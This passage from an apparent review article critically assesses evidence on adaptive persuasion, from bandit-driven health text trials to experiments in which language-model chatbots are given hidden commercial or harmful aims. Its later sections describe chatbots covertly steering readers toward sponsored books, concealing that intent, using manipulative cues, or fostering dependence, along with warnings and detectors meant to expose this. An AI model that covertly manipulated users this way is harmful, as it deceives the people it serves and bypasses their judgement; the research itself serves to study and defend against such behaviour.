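| Best pretested | 24.2% | 26.0% | 19% |
| Random | 25.6% | 20.8% | 23% |
| Adaptive | 26.3% | 18.9% | 27% |

The standard reminder had the highest success rate, but the four groups did not differ clearly on average (p = .50, so chance alone would produce differences this large about half the time). Kaptein and van Halteren found that adaptive messages lost their effectiveness more slowly. Each further reminder reduced the odds of success by about 1.5% in the adaptive group, 4% in the random group, 5% in the control group and 6% in the pretested group. The adaptive group's decline was clearly slower than the control group's (p = .017) and the pretested group's (p = .006), but not the random group's (p = .13).

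Even the advantage over the control group depends on how the researchers modelled the data. The standard reminder lost effectiveness faster than the adaptive messages but still had the highest average success rate, so it probably worked better at the start. But the model used the same starting level for all four groups and varied only their rates of decline, so it could not represent that initial difference.

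The dropout figures are also suggestive at best. The adaptive group's dropout rate was about six percentage points lower than the control group's, but neither this difference (p = .09) nor the difference from the pretested group (p = .06) was statistically significant. The adaptive and random groups barely differed (p = .66).

Variety explains this pattern about as well as learning does. The two groups that always received the same kind of message had more dropouts and faster decline than the two groups whose messages changed. The algorithm also had little to learn from, since customers in the adaptive group received an average of 9.4 reminders, or between two and three of each kind.

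### Fitted, misfitted and random text messages

An experiment on snacking raises the same doubt. *Adaptive persuasive systems* (2012) describes a two-week trial with 73 people who had first completed a questionnaire about which appeals tend to sway them. They kept a food diary for a week, then received one text message a day for another week. One group got the kind of appeal that suited them best according to the questionnaire, a second the kind that suited them least, and a third a random mix. The profiles were fixed in advance, so the trial tested matching messages to people but not learning from their responses to the messages.

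The original analysis concluded that fitted messages worked better than random ones. Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch (2014), in *Persuasive Messages*, reanalysed the same data and did not find this. They included only the 55 people who had made at least two diary entries each week, and they accounted for differences in how much people usually snack.

| Messages | People | Unhealthy snacks per day, before | During | Change |
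|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted | 21 | 1.10 | 0.65 | −40% |
| Misfitted | 16 | 1.21 | 1.27 | +5% |
| Random | 18 | 1.14 | 0.47 | −59% |

Fitted messages beat misfitted ones (p = .02), but so did random messages (p = .003). The random group also improved more than the fitted group, although this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .32). Mayer and colleagues conclude that fitted and random messages work equally well, but 39 people are too few to show this. Their results are compatible with fitted messages preventing anywhere from 0.7 fewer to 0.2 more snacks a day than random ones.

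They suggest that hearing the same kind of appeal every day may bore or annoy people until even a well-chosen appeal stops working. They did not measure either reaction, so this is a guess, but it would also explain why the pretested authority messages did so badly in the email trial.

The results from web shops are more favourable to adaptation, but they leave open whether the gains came from learning or from variety in the appeals. Kaptein reported in 2011 higher revenue with adaptation than in a non-adaptive counterpart. In *Automated adaptive selling*, Kaptein, McFarland and Parvinen (2018) found higher click-through rates with adaptive than with non-adaptive selling in three field studies at online retailers. Such comparisons isolate the effect of learning only if the non-adaptive shop also varies its appeals.

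### How much people differ

Adapting appeals to each person makes sense only if people respond to them differently. The best evidence that they do comes from two experiments on book ratings in *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (Kaptein and Eckles, 2012). In the first, 179 students rated science-fiction novels, each shown with a reason for its selection, such as "Over a million copies sold!" Appeals to consensus and authority raised ratings on average, but the estimated effect of consensus was negative for 41% of the students.

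The 41% figure is probably too high, because noisy estimates make people look more different than they are. If an appeal raised everyone's rating by 0.3 points, but the estimates for individuals had a typical error of 0.5 points, the appeal would seem to backfire for 27% of people. Kaptein and Eckles reduced this problem by pulling each estimate towards the average, but still expected their figure to be an overestimate. The negative effect was statistically clear for only 13% of the students.

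The same caution applies to the claim that authority backfires for up to 35% of people, which Kaptein and van Halteren took from this work. That figure is an upper limit, and it is based on students' opinions of novels rather than on what people buy or do.

The differences between people seem to be real. In the second experiment, 70 students rated books in three sessions about a week apart, and their individual patterns largely persisted, so passing moods could not explain them. The email trial also found differences, as its model fitted the data better when each customer could respond differently to each appeal (p = .006).

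A system may still need a great many messages to discover these differences. Suppose authority works on a customer 30% of the time and scarcity 20% of the time. After *n* messages of each kind, the standard error of the gap between the two observed rates is

√((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / *n*) ≈ 0.61 / √*n*

The true gap of 0.1 reaches twice this error only when *n* is about 148, which means sending one person nearly 300 messages. If the rates were 60% and 20%, ten messages of each kind would be enough. A bandit algorithm can use weaker evidence than this, and data from other customers help it start well. But with nine emails, it can reliably detect only very large differences.

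### HeartSteps and the option of silence

Unlike the email system, HeartSteps, a research app that encourages people to walk, can also send nothing. Up to five times a day, its algorithm estimates the probability that a suggestion would lead to more activity than no suggestion, and sends one with that probability. If the estimate is 70%, it sends a suggestion 70% of the time.

The first trial, HeartSteps V1, lasted 42 days and involved 37 healthy but sedentary adults, according to *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019). It sent suggestions at random, and the researchers used the data to design the learning algorithm for V2, a 90-day trial with people whose blood pressure was in the stage 1 hypertension range. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) describes the algorithm used in V2 to V4 as a contextual bandit, which also takes into account the person's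 situation, such as the time of day, the weather and her recent activity.

The HeartSteps researchers have dealt with message fatigue in three ways, the first of which was to limit how often they sent messages. According to *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (2021), they initially set the probabilities in V1 to produce an average of two suggestions a day, to avoid burdening people or letting them get used to the messages. They later raised the average so that people would be more likely to see at least two.

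The second was to look for fatigue in the data. An earlier paper with the same main title (2020) points out that the effect should shrink over time if people get used to the suggestions or find them burdensome. Because V1 decided at random whether to send each suggestion, researchers can compare the steps people took in the next 30 minutes with and without one, both early and late in the trial. This would detect a shrinking effect but would not distinguish boredom from irritation.

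The third was to include burden in the model. In a simulation based on V1 data, *Online learning in bandits with predicted context* (2023) calculates each person's burden from the suggestions she has already received. The simulated reward has the form

reward = baseline in this situation + (effect of a suggestion in this situation, if sent) + noise

The situation includes burden, meaning how tired a person is of the app's messages. If burden makes a suggestion less effective, a learner given the burden level can learn when not to send one. But a real app can't observe burden directly and would have to infer it from how many messages it has sent, so the simulation gives the learner only a noisy estimate.

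*The Potential Impact of Intelligent Systems for Mobile Health Self-Management Support* reported an older simulation in which a learner could detect when medication reminders were frequent enough to cause burnout. The simulation shows that such a signal can be learned when it exists in the data, but it does not show how often the signal occurs among patients.

### Patterns that arise by chance

An app may seem to have learned something about a person when the pattern is due to chance. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined HeartSteps data from 91 users. For one user, the algorithm predicted after a few days that sending suggestions would almost always help. For another, it usually predicted a benefit when her recent activity at that time of day had been steady, but not when it had been erratic. Chance could produce patterns like these, which look like successful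 personalisation, because it affects which messages the algorithm sends, and the algorithm learns from the responses when choosing what to do next.

To check for this, Ghosh and colleagues proposed rerunning the algorithm many times on simulated users for whom the apparent pattern doesn't exist. Suppose 20 of the 91 real users show a striking pattern. If the reruns typically produce 18 such users by chance, the real result is weak evidence of personalisation, but it is much stronger evidence if they typically produce five.

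The same check would be useful for persuasion profiles. A shop might label a customer as responsive to scarcity because of a few lucky sales, then send her mostly scarcity messages and never learn that other appeals work just as well.

Faults in data collection can also make an algorithm's performance harder to judge. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (2025) describes such a fault in a separate part of HeartSteps that prompted people to get up and move after sitting for a while. Because of a storage problem, whether someone counted as available for a message depended partly on the algorithm.

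### More steps and more messages

In the DIAMANTE trial, Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues compared texts chosen by a learning algorithm with texts chosen at random, in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression (*Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The analysis included 168 people, who used a step-counting app for 24 weeks. A control group received one message a week asking about their mood. The other two groups also received daily texts, which could include feedback on the previous day's steps and a motivational message. The system chose one group's texts at random. For the other group, a bandit algorithm chose the kind of feedback, the kind of motivation and the time of day that it predicted would lead to the most steps.

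The adaptive group's daily steps rose by 19%, far more than in the other two groups. The figures below come from the researchers' statistical model:

| Group | Daily steps at the start | Daily steps after 24 weeks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 3,197 | 3,803 | 19% |
| Random | 3,698 | 3,757 | 1.6% |
| Control | 3,480 | 3,616 | 3.9% |

This is the strongest result in favour of learning among these health trials, but the middle column weakens it. The adaptive group started lowest and finished only about 46 steps a day ahead of the random group. The actual first-day averages were further apart, at 2,277 steps for the adaptive group and 3,471 for the random group. If the adaptive group began during an unusually inactive period, some of its increase may have been a return to normal. The model also allowed each person a different starting level but not a different trend over time,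 which tends to make differences between trends look more certain than they are.

Among the 63 people recruited through San Francisco's public clinics, the adaptive group improved by 31% and did clearly better than the other groups. Among the 105 recruited online, it improved by 12%, and its trend was not clearly different from those of the other groups.

The adaptive group also received more messages. Both daily texts had a "no message" option. Random selection left out the feedback 20% of the time and the motivational message 24% of the time, but the algorithm left them out only 6% and 9% of the time. The algorithm therefore sent about 1.85 messages a day, compared with 1.56 under random selection, or about 48 more per person over the whole trial. So part of the benefit may have come from sending more messages rather than choosing better ones.

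Giving the algorithm the option to send no message has little effect if, as in DIAMANTE, it is rewarded for steps but not penalised for interruptions. The extra messages may have been welcome, however, since people had enrolled in a programme to help them walk more.

### A larger trial without a clear benefit

In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), an overlapping team, report on a much larger trial of the StayWell programme. For 60 days, 1,121 adults received a daily request to rate their mood from 1 to 9. The random and adaptive groups could also get a daily tip based on psychological therapy, such as advice on breaking a task into steps. For the adaptive group, the learner chose the time of day and either one of six kinds of tip or no tip, with the aim of raising mood ratings.

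Depression scores fell by 3.1 points in the adaptive group, 2.5 in the random group and 2.7 in the control group, which received no tips. These differences were not statistically significant (p = .23). Anxiety scores fell by 2.9, 2.1 and 2.2 points in the same groups, respectively, and these differences came closer to significance (p = .053). In an unplanned subgroup analysis, people with milder depression did better with adaptive tips than with random ones, but the researchers found no such benefit among people with more severe symptoms.

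Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that rating one's mood every day may itself help, which would explain the control group's improvement. They also think their algorithm may have had too little data, because it learned about each person only from that person's replies. On average, it sent each kind of tip about eight times, almost exactly as random selection did, although its choices varied more from person to person. They contrast their trial with others in which learning did help, including DIAMANTE and the trial of medication messages by Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence* (2024).

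StayWell's algorithm received some information relevant to fatigue, including which kind of tip it had sent last and how many days had passed since it last sent each kind. It could therefore learn whether repetition lowered a person's mood. It had more trouble with people who stopped replying, because someone too annoyed to answer supplies no mood rating. The researchers acknowledge that missing ratings may have hurt the algorithm's performance.

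The reply rates suggest that extra messages wear people out. The control group answered 81% of the mood requests, compared with 76% in the random group and 74% in the adaptive group, so adapting the tips did not prevent the fall in replies. People who got feedback on every mood rating answered 76% of requests, while those who got it a third of the time answered 80%. These differences are small, and a missed reply could have many causes besides irritation.

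### Learning from responses and inferring personality

A different approach, which marketers call psychological targeting, is to infer a person's personality and write messages to suit it. For example, software might infer from the pages someone has liked that she is extraverted, and show her an advertisement set at a party. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017) reported that messages matched to personality brought up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. The comparison with mismatched messages is an easy test to pass, as the snacking experiment showed.

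In *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026) combined the results of 41 studies and found little support for claims that such targeting works. Digital traces predicted only about 5% of the variation in personality, and messages tailored to personality had negligible effects on behaviour. Once the researchers accounted for flaws in the studies' design and evaluation, the effect of the whole process was close to zero.

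Explaining 5% of the variation in personality scores, as the first step does, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If the scores follow a bell curve, software this accurate would correctly guess whether someone is more or less extraverted than the typical person 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If a matched message gains as much as a mismatched one loses, the seller gets only about 14% of the benefit of knowing everyone's personality perfectly. Perla and colleagues found that even this full benefit was small.

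These findings don't apply directly to systems that learn from a response history. Such a system needs only a customer's responses to earlier scarcity messages, not a measure of her extraversion or an explanation of why scarcity works on her. Kaptein and Eckles found that standard personality measures explained only a small part of the differences in how people responded to appeals, so a system could fail to infer personality and still learn which appeals work.

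A disadvantage of learning from responses is that the system must first send messages and wait for the results. Software that infers personality can tailor the first message, though it may do so badly. A questionnaire about appeals, like the one in the snacking experiment, falls between the two, since it asks people directly what sways them but relies on their knowing the answer. The review by Perla and colleagues is therefore a good reason to doubt companies that claim to persuade people by reading their personalities. The case against learning from responses is weaker and rests on the trials themselves, in which learning has seldom clearly beaten randomly varied messages.

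### What the trials recorded about unwelcome messages

The main results of these health trials concern what people did or how their symptoms changed. They say much less about whether people felt pressed:

| Trial | Main outcome | Evidence about people leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Email reminders | Uploads within 24 hours of opening | Dropout after 30 days without an upload |
| Snacking messages | Unhealthy snacks | Incomplete diaries, excluded from the reanalysis |
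| DIAMANTE | Daily steps | People could reply "STOP"; no comparison of how many did |
| StayWell | Depression, anxiety and replies | 54 people texted "Stop"; no comparison between groups |

None of the four studies reports measuring whether people felt pressured or later had regrets. The web-shop studies report benefits in revenue and clicks, which cannot show either.

The email trial also missed rejections by customers who deleted messages unread. It recorded a success or failure only after a customer opened the email, so someone who deleted every reminder would not have lowered the success rate. She might have been counted as a dropout, but so would a customer who had lost her activity monitor, so dropping out was not a clear sign of rejecting the messages.

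StayWell has the most direct evidence of refusal. Of the 1,272 people who enrolled, 54 told the programme to stop, after an average of 17 days, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. If most of the 54 were in the adaptive group, its messages may have been less welcome, and excluding these people would have made the group look better than it was. An even split between the groups would be somewhat reassuring.

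Participants also had more reason than a shop's customers to tolerate these messages. They had volunteered for a health programme and generally shared its goal. StayWell paid participants $20 for completing a final survey, and DIAMANTE paid $110 for completing two surveys. A low opt-out rate under these conditions is weak evidence of how customers would react to a shop that kept changing its appeal after they refused.

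## Controlled experiments on choice, awareness and resentment

Field trials record how people respond to a message, but seldom whether they noticed its purpose or resented it. In a controlled experiment, researchers can set a system's information and goal, vary one thing at a time, and question people afterwards. The experiments below are less realistic than field trials, though, because most participants were paid online volunteers with little to lose.

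### Steering people by their earlier choices

The closest laboratory test of a system that learns from acceptances and refusals involves no products and no messages. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs, which they call adversaries, to push people towards choices that the researchers had picked in advance. Training on people directly would have taken too long, so they worked in three steps:

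1. They recorded people doing a task under normal conditions and trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from her earlier ones.
2. They trained the adversary by trial and error against this network, and rewarded it when the simulated person did what they wanted.
3. They ran the trained adversary on new people. After each choice, the network updated its summary of the person so far, and the adversary used the summary to decide what she would see next.

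In one task, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and a square on the right, and saw a smiling face if the choice earned a reward or a sad face if it did not. The adversary's goal was to make people prefer one of the squares, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. The 157 people who played against it chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that equal rewards would suggest.

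Simulated games show that the adversary did this through timing. At first it rewarded the target square steadily. Once the player had settled on that square, it assigned rewards to the other one in rounds when she was unlikely to choose it, so she never saw them. If she did choose the other square, it briefly rewarded the target more often until she came back. This last tactic was the closest these experiments came to pressing someone after a refusal, although the player saw only a run of smiling faces.

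The adversary's success depended on an accurate model of people. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained a version against a standard learning algorithm and tested it on the network that imitated human players, it achieved only 58%. The version trained on human data achieved 76% against that network but 70% against real people, so the simulation somewhat overstated its success.

A second task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a human investor received 20 units of money and could give any part of it to the adversary, which played the trustee. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to send back. One version, trained to earn as much as possible and tested on 209 people, repaid generously at first, then cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When someone invested very little early on, it repaid up to 75% to encourage larger investments,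 a tactic that fits Cialdini's principle of reciprocity. Another version, trained to equalise the two players' earnings, left a smaller gap between them than random repayments did, so the same method can also be used to promote fairness.

The remaining task shows that a system can also find weaknesses without data on the individual. People had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary chose the order of the shapes but received no information about their responses. It had learned that people make more errors late in the task, so it put more of the rare shapes there. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

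Nobody starts such a game with a strong preference for the left-hand square. Steering players towards it is presumably easier than selling a coat to someone who does not want one, so the 70% figure is weak evidence of how far a shop could influence its customers.

### Choosing a book with a sponsored adviser

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* used a setting much closer to a real shop. In January and February 2026, 2,012 regular readers of eBooks each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the titles as sponsored. Some people used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five leading language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

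| How people chose | Chose a sponsored book | Score for identifying sponsored books | Change in share keeping the book once told of the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
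| Chatbot told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

If people had picked at random, about 20% would have chosen a sponsored book. The chat format raised this share only a little, while the instruction to persuade raised it a lot. The five models did not differ clearly from one another.

Few people noticed the bias. When the chatbot openly pushed sponsored books, 22.3% of people reported any bias, and when it hid its intent, 14.6% did. The score in the third column is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, and anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. Those who did notice usually identified the right books, so the low scores mostly reflect people who noticed nothing.

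The models did much of their steering by running down the alternatives. They praised nearly every sponsored book warmly and wrote an average of 67 more words about it than about the other books. They were 55 percentage points more likely to add caveats to the other books and 42 points more likely to describe them flatly. Caveats and flat descriptions were the strongest predictors of a reader choosing a sponsored book, followed by linking a book to the reader's tastes. These are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation, and some readers may have prompted both the tactics and the choice. A fact-checking step like the one in PC-CRS would have caught little, because the models rarely fabricated anything outright and faint praise for a rival book contains no false claim.

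Instructing the models to hide their intent made them restrain their persuasion, and in particular they described other books flatly less often. The share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell by about 20 percentage points but was still almost twice the share on the search page.

### What keeping the book can show

After choosing, people could keep their book or take one dollar instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no clear differences between the five groups. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had created real conviction. They argue that people who had merely given in would have abandoned their choice when offered cash.

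Participants could back out privately and without penalty, and those persuaded by a chatbot did so no more often than the others. This is reasonable evidence against one form of the charge of pressure, that people say yes only to end the conversation, but it is limited for several reasons.

The dollar offer is a crude measure of how much people valued their choice. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet roughly two-thirds of people in every group preferred the dollar. With about 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference between any two groups is about 6.6 percentage points, so the test could have missed a moderate drop in how much people valued their choice.

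The design also made it unlikely that anyone would get a bad book. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the decade, and the researchers chose at random which books to sponsor, so a sponsored book was about as good as any other. A shop is more likely to promote whatever earns it the highest margin. The experiment also could not produce the harm that matters most in a shop, which is that someone buys a product when they would rather have bought nothing, because everyone had to choose a book and nobody paid for it.

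People also decided within minutes of choosing, when they may have wanted to stand by their choice. They might have answered differently if asked later.

As a further check, the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored and repeated the offer. In the three groups that had met a persuading chatbot, the share keeping their book fell by about five points from roughly 35%, a loss of about one keeper in seven, compared with about one in thirty in the search group. The researchers interpret this as reactance to perceived manipulation. However, the share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose chatbot had described every book neutrally, so part of the fall may be a response to hearing about the study's purpose.

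Most keepers stood by their choice even then. This is some evidence that people can be steered without coming to dislike what they chose, at least when the options are equally good. The experiment does not show whether they would have made the same choice without the steering, which is the issue in the charge of manipulation.

### Labels, plain facts and live warnings

The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with the warning and "Sponsored" labels, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .47 after correction for multiple comparisons). The uncorrected 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of 1. The labels may have helped a little, but even a 12-point fall would have left almost half of people choosing a sponsored book. This comparison is also less reliable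 than the others because the researchers tested the labelled chatbot about two weeks after the unlabelled one, on newly recruited people.

The labels did not change what the chatbot wrote. It still praised the sponsored books and hedged about the rest, and it occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The researchers suggest that people saw the label as a fact about the book and did not use it to judge the chatbot's advice.

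Plain facts had a similarly weak effect in Halimeh, Jannach and Müller's *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026). In two experiments with 529 people in total, a recommender suggested instant coffees or hotels that matched each person's stated preferences. A language model wrote four kinds of explanation for the suggestions. One left out sustainability, one stated the sustainability facts plainly, one framed the same facts to make them more compelling, and one added what other customers do.

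Stating the facts plainly had almost no effect on people's choices, although people rated the explanations more highly. With framing, 69% chose a more sustainable option, and with the appeal to other customers, 67% did. This is unusually direct evidence that adapting the wording can change choices while the options stay the same. It also poses a problem for disclosure, because the wording that worked was a form of persuasion.

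A more intrusive kind of warning had a much larger effect. In Smith, Eslami and colleagues' *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. It might, for example, push someone who asked about managing money towards risky investments. About half of them saw live warnings, which worked as follows:

- After the chatbot's third reply, a notice stated that it could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure it had just used.
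- From then on, a small tag marked each reply that contained a manipulative tactic.
- Anyone who clicked on a reply saw the relevant phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it might work on her, and the hidden aim behind it.

People rated how true a statement was, from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Without warnings, their ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot promoted, compared with 3.3 points (78% less) with warnings. The warnings had a smaller effect on whether people planned to follow the advice than on how ethical they thought the chatbot was.

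These warnings may have worked better than the "Sponsored" label because they pointed to the persuasive phrase and explained its purpose, whereas the label only identified the product that someone had paid to promote. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the result to the wording of the warning alone. One measured a choice between books and the other a rating on a slider. People who had just read that a chatbot was manipulating them may also have felt they ought to report an unchanged opinion.

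A consumer group also could not simply offer these warnings to shoppers, because the tags came from the chatbot's own plan, in which it named its tactic before writing each reply. Smith and colleagues also tried to detect the tactics from the text. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies separately and agreed only moderately, and a language model hardly agreed with either of them (a kappa of at most 0.11, where 0 is chance agreement).

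### Manipulative cues and changed minds

Warnings of this kind assume that the flagged tactics are what moves people. The largest set of experiments on the question casts doubt on that. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind report nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a sum between two investment funds, or compared two food supplements. They then saw one of three things:

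- a set of cards with one-sided arguments;
- Gemini 3 Pro with a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy, and an instruction not to deceive;
- Gemini 3 Pro with a covert goal and an instruction to use specific manipulative cues.

One of the researchers' two separate measures was how often the chatbot used any of eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. A language model counted these in the policy conversations only, because the researchers had not validated its judgements on the others. The chatbot used cues in 30.3% of replies when it was instructed to, and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal.

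The second was how much people's views changed. The researchers recorded whether those views became stronger or reversed, and whether people would act on them, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

| Subject | Chatbots compared with the cards | Effect of adding the manipulative instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both strengthened and reversed more views, and won more petition signatures | No clear difference |
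| Finance | Both strengthened and reversed more views, and more people staked their bonus | More strengthened views, but no other clear difference |
| Health | Only the manipulative version reversed more views; the other strengthened fewer than the cards did | More reversed views |

In the policy conversations, the manipulative instructions more than tripled the number of replies containing manipulative cues, with no clear gain in persuasion. Rewarding that chatbot for changing minds would therefore have done little to reinforce manipulation in those conversations, though it would have reinforced it somewhat in the other two subjects.

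Results for individual cues were also inconsistent. People were less likely to come to agree with the chatbot when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked an out-group or tried to make them doubt their surroundings. These correlations are weak, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of tests. The chatbot may also have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting.

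The experiments had no group that talked to a neutral chatbot, so part of the chatbots' advantage over the cards may come from conversation itself. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, and this would make the chatbots look weaker by comparison. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a finding from one country may not hold in another.

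*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in chatbot conversations with 1,035 people who had asked for everyday advice. Some of the chatbots had a hidden aim, such as making a lonely user depend on them. Four existing methods of detecting manipulation or persuasion gave results that did not correspond to how much people's beliefs had changed. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, and their predictions had correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual change.

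Counting manipulative phrases is therefore different from measuring how many people change their minds. The phrase count can still matter: if manipulation is wrong because it bypasses a person's judgement, a false claim of urgency is objectionable even when the person ignores it. A chatbot that persuades many people without using any of the eight cues may be giving them good reasons, or it may be leaving out relevant facts.

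### Tailoring the argument and tailoring the tone

A chatbot can adapt to a person by changing its arguments or its manner. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) separated the two. They asked 240 Americans who had invested before to rank three real but anonymised drug companies as long-term investments, discuss them with GPT-5.4, and rank them again.

The experiment had four groups of 60 participants. In the first, the chatbot matched its tone to each participant's personality, using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts, for example. In the second, it tied its arguments to each participant's circumstances and values, such as their job, income, age and household. It did both in the third group and neither in the fourth. In every group, the chatbot defended a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, went through the same six stages of argument, and could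 use only the facts about the companies that participants had also seen.

| | Arguments not tailored | Arguments tailored | Tone not matched | Tone matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% | 40.8% | 53.3% |
| Average movement towards the chatbot's ranking (at most 4) | 0.98 | 1.48 | 1.25 | 1.22 |

Movement here is how much closer a person's ranking gets to the chatbot's. The distance between the two rankings is the number of places by which each company's position differs, added up over the three companies. If the chatbot ranks the companies A, B, C and a person starts with B, A, C, then A and B are each one place out, so the distance is 2. If the person then adopts the chatbot's ranking, the distance falls to 0, which is a movement of 2.

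Tailoring the arguments roughly doubled the odds of moving further towards the chatbot's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% interval 1.23 to 3.38). Matching the tone had no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. It may have led a few more people to change their rankings (p = .044 before correction), but it did not bring them closer to the chatbot's view.

People could tell when the chatbot was using their personal details, and they felt more influenced, but they did not rate it as more correct, trustworthy or likeable. Their decisions also changed, which a company monitoring only satisfaction scores would have missed.

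Tailoring the arguments affected how participants ranked the companies, but there is no sign that it affected their willingness to invest. Participants also rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each company, and these ratings shifted towards the chatbot's view by 27.6 points with tailored arguments and 27.4 points without.

In this experiment, personal details made the chatbot's advice more persuasive but no more suitable. The researchers had rotated the chatbot through all six possible rankings regardless of who it was talking to. It used a person's age and income to defend whichever ranking it was assigned, and would have done the same for the opposite ranking. Tailored arguments can still give people better reasons, since someone close to retirement should perhaps weigh a risky stock differently from someone aged 25.

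Rahman and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues both review the conflicting evidence on whether personalisation increases persuasion. In 2024, Sandra Matz and colleagues found that AI-written messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than untailored ones. Other studies found that political messages tailored to demographic and political profiles were no more persuasive than generic ones. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in 2025 that personalisation made political conversations only slightly more persuasive, and that the amount of factual information mattered more. In their review, Perla and colleagues found that matching messages to personality had negligible effects.

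The results probably conflict partly because the studies tailored different things for different decisions. A person's age and income matter to an investment decision in a way that her extraversion does not, and they may matter less to her view of a trade policy. This would reconcile the result of Rahman and colleagues for tailored arguments with the weak results for tone and personality. It would not explain why Matz and colleagues found benefits from psychological tailoring, and no experiment here has compared several kinds of tailoring across several kinds of decision.

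This research tests whether a description of a person helps to persuade her. None of it tests a persuasion profile in the sense of a record of which appeals have worked on her.

### When advice causes resentment

Persuasion can also backfire. In 2004, the marketing researchers Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann reported four studies of unsolicited advice that contradicted a shopper's own first impression. Such advice could provoke reactance, and some people then deliberately chose against the recommendation rather than just ignoring it. This kind of refusal is especially misleading for a system that learns from responses, because a shopper may reject an item only because the system recommended it, and the system would record that she dislikes the item.

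The investors in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues behaved differently. Almost half of them began as far as possible from the chatbot's ranking. People who began further away judged its advice less correct, but they moved more towards it, partly because they had more room to move. Only one of the 240 ended up further away than before. The difference may be because these people had signed up to talk to an adviser, and the researchers had told the chatbot to remind them that the decision was theirs and never to ask them to change it.

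Wording also affects resentment. For *Polite But Boring?* (2026), Cox, Wester and van Berkel asked 158 people to imagine that they were about to do something inadvisable, such as eating fast food despite high blood pressure. Each person told a chatbot of this plan and received a single correction in one of three styles. The direct version told the person what she should not do and what she should do instead. The polite version asked whether she had considered something healthier. The third let its disapproval slip and then corrected itself ("less nutritious. Sorry, what I meant is…"). People then rated the message from 1 to 7:

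| Style | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 |
| Slip and correction | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 |

The polite style made people least angry and was also the most persuasive, although some found it dull. If real behaviour follows the same pattern, a system that maximises acceptance would learn to be polite even without a penalty for irritating users. The company's and the user's interests would then align, at least on the wording of a single message.

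The experiment by Cox and colleagues provides little evidence about repeated messages, because no participant received a correction again after rejecting it. A courteous suggestion may become irritating when it arrives every day. Participants also only imagined the hamburger, and even the direct style scored well below the middle of the anger scale. People looking forward to a real dinner might have reacted more strongly.

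Cox and colleagues also mention earlier research by Christopher Carpenter and Alexandre Pascual on ending a request with a reminder that the person is free to refuse. People found such requests less threatening than direct or polite ones and complied with them more often. The reminder is true and respectful, but a system could learn to add it simply because it raises the acceptance rate.

People can object to an appeal on moral grounds even when it does not irritate them. In 2016, Oliviero Stock, Marco Guerini and Fabio Pianesi presented people with moral dilemmas in which a human or a machine tries to persuade someone for a good end, using plain argument, an appeal to positive emotions, an appeal to negative emotions, or a lie. Participants found persuasion mildly acceptable overall and judged machines no differently from humans. The validity of the argument significantly affected their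 judgements. On this evidence, a false stock warning would be less acceptable than a true one, whoever sent it. The dilemmas concerned single acts of persuasion, so they do not show what people think of a machine that records which attempts work on them.

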